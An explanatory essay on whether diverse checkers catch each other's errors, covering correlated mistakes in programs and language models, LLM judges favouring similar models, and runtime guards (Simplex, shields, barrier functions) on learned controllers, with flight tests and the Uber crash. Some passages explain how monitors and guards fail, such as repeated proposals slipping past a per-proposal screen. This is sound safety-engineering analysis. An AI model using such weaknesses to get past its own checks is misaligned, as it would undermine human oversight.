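The averages overstate how well voting worked against shared mistakes. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the mean for single programs would be about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. About 44% of single programs failed at least once, compared with 32% of the voting groups. An improvement this modest is expected when a large minority of versions make the same mistake. None of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so a team that happened to choose it would have done better on this task with a single program than with the average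 voting group. Nobody could have known that in advance, though, and the result covers only one small specification.

### Do language models make the same errors?

Many systems now use one language model to check another, and their designers often choose models from different companies in the hope that the errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

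Buying the checker from another company helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first set. On the second set, after also adjusting for features such as shared architecture, the difference was about 7 points. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so it may still be the better checker, but its advantage is smaller than its accuracy suggests.

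These percentages exclude cases where one model is wrong and the other is right, so they don't measure the share of errors that a checker would miss. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring that share by using one model's answers to grade another's. This method counted every wrong answer the two models shared as correct, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company as the grader.

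Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested models that were explicitly asked to judge. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers from other models were correct, without seeing the right answer. To measure how similar a judge was to the model it judged, Goel and colleagues had to allow for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, and two that are 50% accurate on only 50%. Their measure is

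(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected figure is for independent models with the same accuracies. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Their version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the judged model. One Qwen model judged a smaller model from the same family to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

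Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models that have little in common may all choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using the other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same mistake. They tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, and errors still coincided more than chance predicts.

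They also looked for a way to choose pairs of models that share fewer errors. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns compress into less space. They corrected this measure for the mix of characters in the texts. On a scale like Goel and colleagues', the average excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs most similar by this measure and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors (0.141 against 0.139). The compression measure could help a designer shortlist pairs, but the link is modest (a rank correlation of about −0.2, after allowing for accuracy and meaning), and the study did not test any pairs as worker and checker.

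### Are learned and hand-engineered parts more different?

If two language models share so many errors, a hand-engineered checker seems the obvious alternative. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence about this, because they compared programs with programs or language models with language models.

Littlewood and Miller's model gives a reason to expect some benefit from checking a learned model with written rules, since training on examples and writing rules are very different methods and should have different hard cases. The pharmacy system MEDIC offers a little support, because its written rules withheld drafts on hard prescriptions for which a separate learned model still produced confident directions. A rule can easily detect a missing dose, however confident a model is. But the comparison did not measure how many errors a second learned model would have caught as a checker.

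A rule also loses its advantage if it depends on the part it checks. Suppose a language model misreads 5 mg as 50 mg, and a rule compares the dose in the model's output with a limit of 100 mg. The rule will accept the wrong dose. A shared sensor or specification can likewise cause both parts to fail together. Littlewood and colleagues are similarly cautious about *functional diversity*, where subsystems use different inputs and physical principles. It protects against the failure of a particular sensor, but any claim that the subsystems' design faults will not coincide needs its own evidence.

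People and language models can also have trouble with the same part of a task. Four of Knight and Leveson's students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited-precision comparison the specification required. In 2026, some programs written by coding agents failed on a similar point because they compared a different angle from the one the reference program used, which was again equivalent only in exact arithmetic. Ron and colleagues blame an ambiguity in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought the specification was sound and the students had misunderstood numerical analysis.

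The risk that a checker shares the mistakes of the model it checks matters more now that language models write much of the code. Even a checker made entirely of readable rules may contain a misconception from the model that wrote them, and the model it checks may have the same misconception. A direct test would count how many of one model's real errors a learned checker and a hand-engineered checker each miss.

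### The price in false alarms

A second checker can reduce missed errors, but it also raises the number of false alarms if either checker can stop the system. The combined false-alarm rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of sound cases that both reject. Differences between the checkers help them catch more errors, but are also likely to shrink this overlap, which brings the combined rate closer to the full sum.

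Suppose checkers S and W each reject 2% of the model's 99,000 correct outputs, which is 1,980 false alarms per checker. W alone catches 800 of the model's 1,000 errors, with about 2.5 false alarms for each error caught. If S misses 60% of the 200 errors that W misses, adding S catches another 80. It could also add as many as 1,980 false alarms, or about 25 for each extra error caught. Whether S is worth adding depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

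The programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment show the same trade-off. Program 22 would have been a much better checker for program 8 than program 20 would have been, but it was wrong on 9,620 tests that program 8 got right, and each would have been a false alarm. Program 20 would have raised only 613 false alarms. Counting only the failures on which the checker was right, program 22 would have caught 287 more than program 20 and raised 9,007 more false alarms, or about 31 for each extra failure caught.

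Knight and Leveson describe two systems where it was acceptable to stop whenever the programs disagreed. In the Swedish railway network around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. The pilots had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Without such a fallback, a false alarm may do as much harm as the error the checker was meant to catch.

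## How does a hand-engineered guard limit a learned controller?

The railway signals near Gothenburg could turn red whenever two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is safe. A moving car needs distance to stop and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so a guard on either has to intervene while there is still time to recover.

Learned controllers usually still need a hand-engineered guard after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) describes a learned controller that turns a simulated spacecraft while keeping it from pointing in a forbidden direction. Training penalised violations, but the controller still had a violation rate of 2.66% in randomised tests.

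### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a guard is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha presented in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha illustrates the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A team has a fast program that it can't verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

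A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can say whether the command is the right one. Sha therefore has the guard check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine.

A Simplex system runs in control cycles, often many per second. In each cycle, the learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command. The guard predicts where the machine would be at the end of the cycle if it carried out that command. If the fallback controller, which engineers have verified, could still keep the machine safe from there, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise, the guard discards the command and hands control to the fallback.

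*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the *recoverable region* as the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. The machine starts inside this region, and the guard lets through only commands that keep it there. The fallback also keeps it there, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the learned controller proposes. A state can be harmless now and still lie outside the region, as when a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at full speed.

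Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Boeing developed a sophisticated controller for normal flight and based the secondary controller on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions where the secondary one can keep it stable. The 747's laws would have had no role if Boeing had used only the controller that flies better, but they are a useful fallback because they are simple and engineers understand them well.

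The unverified part can also be a person. After surgery, some patients can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to remain safe no matter when or how often they press it.

### A car that must stop in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. The brakes take 0.5 s to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *τ* and braking *b*, the stopping distance is

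*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/12 = 10 + 33.3,

or about 43 m. At this speed, a gap of 44 m is inside the recoverable region. At 25 m/s the car would need about 65 m, so the same gap would be outside it.

The guard decides only once per cycle, so it must act before the gap shrinks to about 43 m. If a cycle lasts 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m before the next decision, so even at a steady speed the guard must start the fallback once the gap is below 45.3 m. If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car would end the cycle closer and faster, so the guard must reject that command at any gap below about 46.5 m.

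These distances depend on the assumed deceleration. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 m to stop. A guard set for 6 m/s² would begin braking with 43.3 m left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If engineers set the guard for the wet road, it would brake 33 m too early on every dry road.

For most machines, no short formula describes the recoverable region, so engineers compute a conservative approximation. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that the approximation errors accumulate, so the guard may switch to the fallback unnecessarily. Their software enlarges the region during operation. After the guard blocks a command, the software analyses the state the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback would be safe from there, it adds that state to the region, and the guard will not block a similar command next time.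 If it can't, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would steer the machine back into the region. They also complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, though the design guarantees nothing without that verification.

### Shields and barrier functions

Handing all control to the fallback is often more than the situation requires. With a gap of 46 m, the car's guard must reject an acceleration of 3 m/s² but could safely allow 1.7 m/s². Two later designs restrict the learned controller's choices instead of taking over completely.

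*Shielding* suits an agent that picks from a short list of actions, such as a warehouse robot that can wait or move one square in any direction. Before the robot starts work, software marks every situation in which the robot has collided with something. It then marks every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked situation, such as being in a dead-end aisle with a forklift coming in behind. It repeats this step until it finds no more to mark. The unmarked situations form the recoverable region. While the robot works, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked situation, and the learned agent chooses among the rest. At least one action always remains, because the software would have marked any situation where none did.

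*Control barrier functions* do a similar job when commands vary continuously. Engineers define a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive when there is room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The guard permits only commands for which

*dh/dt* ≥ −*γh*,

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin *h* changes and *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. In words, the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. (The general form replaces *γh* with any suitable increasing function of *h*.)

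For a drone flying towards a wall, *h* could be the distance to the wall. If *γ* is 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 m away and at up to 1 m/s from 2 m away. If the learned controller proposes 4 m/s at 2 m, the guard substitutes 1 m/s, the permitted speed closest to the proposal. When several limits apply, the guard finds the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem in every cycle. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes this kind of filter for satellites. After a fault, a current spacecraft enters a "safe mode", in which it recharges from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. The programme's engineers wanted a less drastic response, such as a filter, that can keep the spacecraft on its mission.

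The inequality keeps a machine safe only if the machine can brake hard enough to obey it. In the wall example, a drone that follows the limit at 5 m/s has to slow at 2.5 m/s². From 100 m away, the same rule would permit 50 m/s and then require braking at 25 m/s², far more than an ordinary drone can manage. The function *h* has to account for the machine's braking, so engineers still have to work out the recoverable region.

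### Two tests in the air

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard of this family on a modified F-16 fighter. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The guard repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and takes the smallest margin along the simulated path as *h*. It then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback a weight of

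*λ* = *e*^(−*βh*),

where *β* sets how close to a limit the guard begins to act. Far from any limit the weight is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit it is 1 and the fallback has full control.

Over five flights in September 2024, the team ran 14 test scenarios in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and position limits. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the engineers had capped the commanded g-force, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than they had modeled.

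In one test, the guard began to take over after about 100 seconds, as the aircraft neared the edge of its permitted airspace. It returned control at about 150 seconds, when the pilot turned away, and intervened again at about 180 seconds, when he turned back. Because the pilot was trying to break the limits, this test is weak evidence of how often the guard would intervene in ordinary flight. The tests did show some drawbacks: the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the guard began to act while the altitude floor was still fairly far away. A stronger fallback near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

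Those flights had a human pilot. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, put a guard on a learned controller that flies a drone through simulated forests. The guard remembers obstacles that the drone's depth camera has seen in the last 15 seconds, limits the drone's velocity with barrier constraints, and backs the drone out along its own path when it gets too close to something. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without it:

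| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

With the guard, 90 fewer missions ended in crashes, 56 more succeeded and 37 more timed out. The guard therefore helped the drone reach its goal as well as avoid trees, and its main drawback was the additional timeouts, in which the drone stayed intact but did not reach its goal. Success rose most in the densest forests, from 6.7% to 46.7%. But the drone averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 m/s, trees were the only hazard, and the evidence comes from one company's simulation.

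Lee claims no formal guarantee for this guard, and its 22% crash rate would not support one. An earlier safety layer in the same system had a proof that the drone could stop within the free space it had measured, but the proof did not apply because the simulated drone took 0.24 s to begin responding to a command and then changed speed only gradually. In a pilot test of the guard's first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the guard's fallback was flying the drone, and most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera.

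### Can engineers replace the learned part freely?

Lee tried the same guard on six versions of the learned controller, and success rose by 30 to 34 percentage points for every one. Being able to keep the guard while changing the controller is part of the appeal of Simplex. If the safety argument concerns only the guard and the fallback, engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the argument, which saves a lot of work when models change every few months and verification is slow. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such designs can give strong assurance for a whole system with only weak assumptions about its learned parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

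A guard like this also avoids much of the difficulty with joint failures. The designer of checkers S and W had to know which errors the model makes. A guard with a correct recoverable region stops every dangerous command, so its designer doesn't need to know which ones the controller tends to propose. If the region is wrong, the harm again depends on how the controller behaves. Using the dry-road braking figure, for example, will do little harm if the controller keeps its distance, but a lot if it habitually drives up to the limit.

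*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a filter was added to a network that flies a drone through narrow mazes. Without the filter, the untrained network hit a wall on every flight. With the filter, the same untrained network never touched a wall, but it never reached a goal either. The filter also kept the drone within its limits while the researchers changed the network's weights in flight.

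So the guard's protection may carry over to a new controller, but performance does not. In the same study, a drone flown by a network trained without the filter came to a standstill in a test maze once the researchers added the filter. A guard can also make an aircraft less stable if the controller keeps learning in flight. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), the learned part adjusts itself to reduce the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual motion. The guard increases that difference when it changes a command. Unless the engineers correct for this, the learned part treats the increase as its own error and counteracts the guard more strongly.

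A guard can also interrupt useful behaviour. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to protect a learned controller that keeps small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. A barrier on the controller's actions did not measurably improve safety, because it checked only one step ahead and cut short avoidance manoeuvres that the controller had learned to carry out over several steps. Giving the controller a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions, without restricting its actions, reduced near midair collisions by 90%. The result probably counts against short-horizon barriers more than against guards in general. The method that worked also lacks a guard's main advantage, because safety depends on how the learned controller responds to that estimate, so a team that replaced the controller would have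 to test it again.

### When the controller can try again

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, show that the promise of free replacement fails for one common kind of guard. This guard examines each proposal separately, with a statistical test or a learned scoring model, and wrongly admits, say, 5% of dangerous ones. Many current planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If every proposal is dangerous and the guard's mistakes are independent, the chance that it admits at least one in *k* tries is

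1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner doesn't have to be trying to defeat the guard. It only has to keep trying.

Independence made a pair of checkers safer because both had to fail before an error got through, but it makes repeated tries riskier because a single wrong admission is enough. If the guard's mistakes all coincided, the chance of a wrong admission would stay at 5% however often the planner tried. If they never coincided, it would reach 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

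A team could limit the planner to 50 tries and tighten the test until it let through only 0.1% of dangerous proposals, which would bring the total back to about 5%. The stricter test would also reject more safe proposals.

Wan and colleagues address this by certifying the whole set of allowed actions before checking any proposal. In the car example, with a gap of 46 m at 20 m/s, the set contains every acceleration up to about 1.7 m/s². If the distance sensor may be wrong by half a metre, the guard has to use a gap of 45.5 m, and the upper limit falls to about 0.4 m/s². The guard compares every proposal with the same limit, whether the planner submits 50 or 5,000. A dangerous proposal can get through only if the limit is wrong, for instance because the sensor was off by more than half a metre, and submitting more proposals doesn't make that more likely.

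They prove that no weaker condition will do if the guarantee is to hold for every possible controller. With the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out a dangerous proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains a dangerous action. For a whole journey, they show that

*P(violation)* ≤ *Γ* + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

Here *Γ* is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range the guard allows for, *ε*ₜ is the chance that the guard miscalculates the set at step *t*, and *η* is the risk remaining in the engineers' proof about the fallback. The middle term grows with the length of the journey. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of error at each could add up to 3.6%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the guard compute the set with fixed rules and no random sampling, which makes every *ε*ₜ zero.

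The objection mainly concerns designs that generate many candidates and screen them one at a time. Shields and barrier functions already define a set of allowed actions, and the original Simplex design checks one proposal per cycle. All three meet the condition when the guard has accurate information about the machine's state and a correct model of the machine.

The guarantee also requires that the learned controller have no way to reach the motors except through the guard, and no way to enlarge the certified set. If engineers save time by skipping the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence has no guard. Narrowing the certified set to actions the controller has suggested would be harmless, because that can only remove actions. The proof covers only one guard on one path to the motors, so a vehicle with separate guards on its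 steering and brakes would need a new calculation.

Even a perfect set of rules can't make up for missing information. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and the guard's readings are the same in both. For a car, the two situations might be an empty road and a road with a pedestrian the camera missed. Wan and colleagues prove that the guard's chance of allowing the action in the dangerous situation, plus its chance of refusing it in the safe one, must be at least 1. A guard that allows the action in only 1% of dangerous cases must refuse it in at least 99% of safe ones. If the readings differ somewhat, the sum can fall to 1 − *δ*, where *δ* runs from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. Engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous situation in advance, or keep to actions that are safe in both. Otherwise the guard has to use the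 fallback.

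## What can a guard do when the system's view of the world is learned?

The guard in the braking example had the correct distance to the obstacle. A real car has to estimate that distance from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), usually with learned software. If the software misses a pedestrian, the guard applies its braking rule correctly to data that doesn't include the pedestrian, and lets the car drive on.

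Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge that such a system needs. The *local model* is its picture of its current surroundings, which for a car include the road layout, the signs and the positions of other road users. The *domain model* describes how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write a guard's domain model by hand and verify it. The local model is harder to check because the car has no independent record of its surroundings to compare it with.

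### Guards that need no learned perception

Some guards need only a very simple local model. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a *geofence*, a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guard uses no learned or other AI component and engineers can verify the guard by established methods.

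Designers can sometimes change the job so that this kind of guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus that shares its route with pedestrians and other vehicles has to recognise them. The bus no longer needs sophisticated perception if the operator gives it an isolated track.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a car on a public road *unassuredly guarded* if its guard depends on learned perception. The car may be safe, but its engineers can't give a strong argument that the guard will rarely fail. Some researchers try to prove that small changes in an image won't change a network's output. So far they have managed this only for fairly simple networks, not for a car's object detector. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the output is correct, since a network can be consistently wrong.

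One compromise is automatic emergency braking, in which conventional software only has to detect that something is ahead. It covers few of the ways a car can crash. One study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Some of these systems also use learned perception, so the guard again depends on a learned view of the world.

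### Which arrangements can engineers assure?

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven arrangements, beginning with a learned system that has no guard. These five are the most instructive:

| Arrangement | Source of the guard's local model | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| Action guard on the shared model | The same learned perception that the driving software uses | No |
| Action guard with its own model | A second, different learned perception system | No |
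| Action guard on a combined model | One model built from two different learned perception systems | Weakly |
| Backup guard | Conventional sensors and software | Yes, for the hazards it can detect |
| Combined model plus backup guard | Learned perception for the action guard, conventional sensing for the backup | Yes, and the backup should act less often |

An action guard that relies on the shared model can have perfect rules and still offer no protection to a pedestrian the model has missed, because a rule about keeping a safe distance from pedestrians has no effect if the model contains none. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this weakness affects both Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and Nvidia's Safety Force Field, which are meant to keep a car out of dangerous situations.

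Giving the guard its own perception system should make the car safer. This system can also be simpler than the main one, because it doesn't need to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian or work out where either is looking. It can put a generous "safety box" around any object. Bloomfield and Rushby still don't count this arrangement as assured, because some scenes are hard for any system and nobody can show that two perception systems will rarely fail together. They cite a Cruise robotaxi and a pedestrian who had been thrown under its wheels, and ask whether any test set would have included such a case. The two systems' local models may also disagree when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms.

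The backup guard is the only part of the table that supports a strong claim, but its interventions are crude. Suppose the driving software correctly identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. An action guard with better perception might have changed lanes earlier as a precaution, so that the backup didn't have to act. Similarly, a limitation system in a nuclear power station keeps the plant within safe bounds while it runs, so the shutdown system has to stop it less often.

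"Assured" in the table therefore means assured against the hazards that the backup can detect. Those may be all the hazards that matter for a geofence, but they leave out much of what could go wrong on a city street. To narrow this gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an eighth arrangement, with several backup guards for different conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway guard could use cameras and conventional software to detect hazards further ahead and slow the car gently. Engineers would also have to assure the extra component that recognises the conditions and chooses the guard.

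### A pedestrian the car had detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system built by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

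| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
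| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system combined its cameras, radar and lidar by favouring some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change the software predicted that she would stay where she was or, once a classification had lasted a moment, move along the lane beside it as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

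At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was about 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. The car in the earlier example needed 43 m to stop from that speed, so a guard with the same braking rule would have had plenty of room. But if the guard had used Uber's local model, it would not have braked, because that model placed the pedestrian in the next lane.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had reserved hard braking for collisions the car could avoid. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

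The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, with a separate local model built from its own radar and camera. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate how well the system would have worked, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. They still suggest that a fairly simple guard that didn't rely on Uber's local model could have prevented the death.

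Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor. Better methods are now in use, but nobody knows how to assure them. Bloomfield and Rushby favour having the local model predict what the sensors should detect next, and correcting the model when the prediction is wrong. An object's history counts for more than a momentary reading, and the system can continuously check the model by the size of its prediction errors. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the system can infer that an undetected object, such as a white truck against clouds, is blocking the view, and drive more cautiously.

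### What no guard can work out

Better software can recover information that a system has thrown away, but not information that the sensors never collected. As Wan and colleagues proved, a guard can't be both reliable and useful if its readings are the same in a safe situation and a dangerous one. Their general formula is

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *ᾱ* is an upper limit on the chance of wrongly allowing an action, *β* is the chance of wrongly refusing it, and *δ* measures how much the guard's readings differ between the safe and dangerous situations. The result holds because a guard can respond only to its readings, so its chances of allowing the action in the two situations can differ by at most *δ*. If it allows the action with probability 1 − *β* when the action is safe, it must allow it with probability at least 1 − *β* − *δ* when the action is dangerous.

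Suppose a camera's readings of an empty road at night and of the same road with a pedestrian in dark clothes differ by *δ* = 0.3. A guard that lets the car continue on 95% of empty roads will also let it continue at least 65% of the time when the pedestrian is present. If adding a lidar raises *δ* to 0.9, that minimum falls to 5%. Watching for longer helps only if some of the extra readings differ between the two situations.

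The limit applies to whatever information reaches the guard. Processing can remove differences between readings but can't create new ones, so a guard that receives only the finished local model never has a larger *δ* than one with access to the raw sensor data. Uber's lidar recorded a woman's successive positions as she walked across the road towards the car's lane. Each time the system reclassified her, the local model could have been the same as for a stationary object. In that case, a guard that relied on the model could not have told the two apart, but one that used the sensor data could have.

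A car with poor sensors can still be safe. At night, it can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect a pedestrian. That speed is safe whether or not anyone is there.

### Letting the guard use learned outputs

Safety standards normally keep unverified learned outputs out of a guard. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work out when engineers could relax this rule. They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which adapts the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. Its guard uses a hand-engineered program that groups lidar points into solid objects without trying to classify them. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least

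*kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 m, it would detect an obstacle 0.6 m high from 40 m away. A car with the brakes from the earlier example can stop within 40 m if it is going no faster than about 19 m/s, so that becomes its speed limit.

If the learned software misses an obstacle that this program has found, the guard stops the car. But the guard has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for something harmless in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives the guard the output of the learned lane detector. The guard then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Before braking, the guard also sends the obstacle's location to the planning software, which can then propose another path.

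The guard is meant to compensate for errors in the learned obstacle detector. It may use another learned output only if neither that output nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. Lane detection can meet this condition. Software that prepares the obstacle detector's input can't, because a single fault in it could cause errors in both the detector and the guard.

When only the obstacle detector fails, the guard protects the car as well as before. When the lane detector fails too, the protection is weaker. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error leads directly to a bad driving decision, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. If both detectors are wrong, the chance of a bad decision is

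- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no guard,
- *f*₁ with a guard that ignores lanes,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with a guard that uses them.

If *f*₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, these come to 60%, 20% and 40%.

Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. They argue that a guard may assume correct lanes just as it assumes working brakes. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both detectors may use the same camera and lidar data, even though the paper's condition rules out one feeding the other. Glare or fog could then disturb both at once, whereas brakes don't usually fail because an obstacle is hard to detect. The case in which the guard is weaker may therefore be more common than you would expect from the two detectors' separate error rates.

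The team tested the design in simulation with stationary obstacles and clear weather, and assumed that the sensors and the lane detector worked. They made the learned driver fail to react to each obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in its lane, the learned driver crashed in all ten runs without a guard, while both the old guard and the new one stopped the car every time. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no car crashed. Without a guard, the learned driver finished all ten of these runs, in about 10.5 seconds each. It finished one run with the old guard and seven with the new one, and those took about 15 seconds each.

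The learned driver in these tests could not accept suggestions from the guard, so the team tested the guard's suggestions separately in another simulator. There, the planning software changed course in time to finish 29 of 39 runs. The results show that lane information can prevent many unnecessary stops, but no run included a lane error, so they don't measure how much relying on that information reduces safety.

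### How much of a driverless car should engineers write by hand?

Driverless-car companies disagree about how much of this hand-engineered structure to keep. At one extreme, an *end-to-end* system uses a single neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) makes the general case for learning. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so any advantage from hand-written knowledge is temporary.

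Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, made the company's more specific case in a post on 25 October 2025, as Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reports. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For instance, an engineer would have to decide when a car may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle, whereas a network can learn such judgements from human driving.

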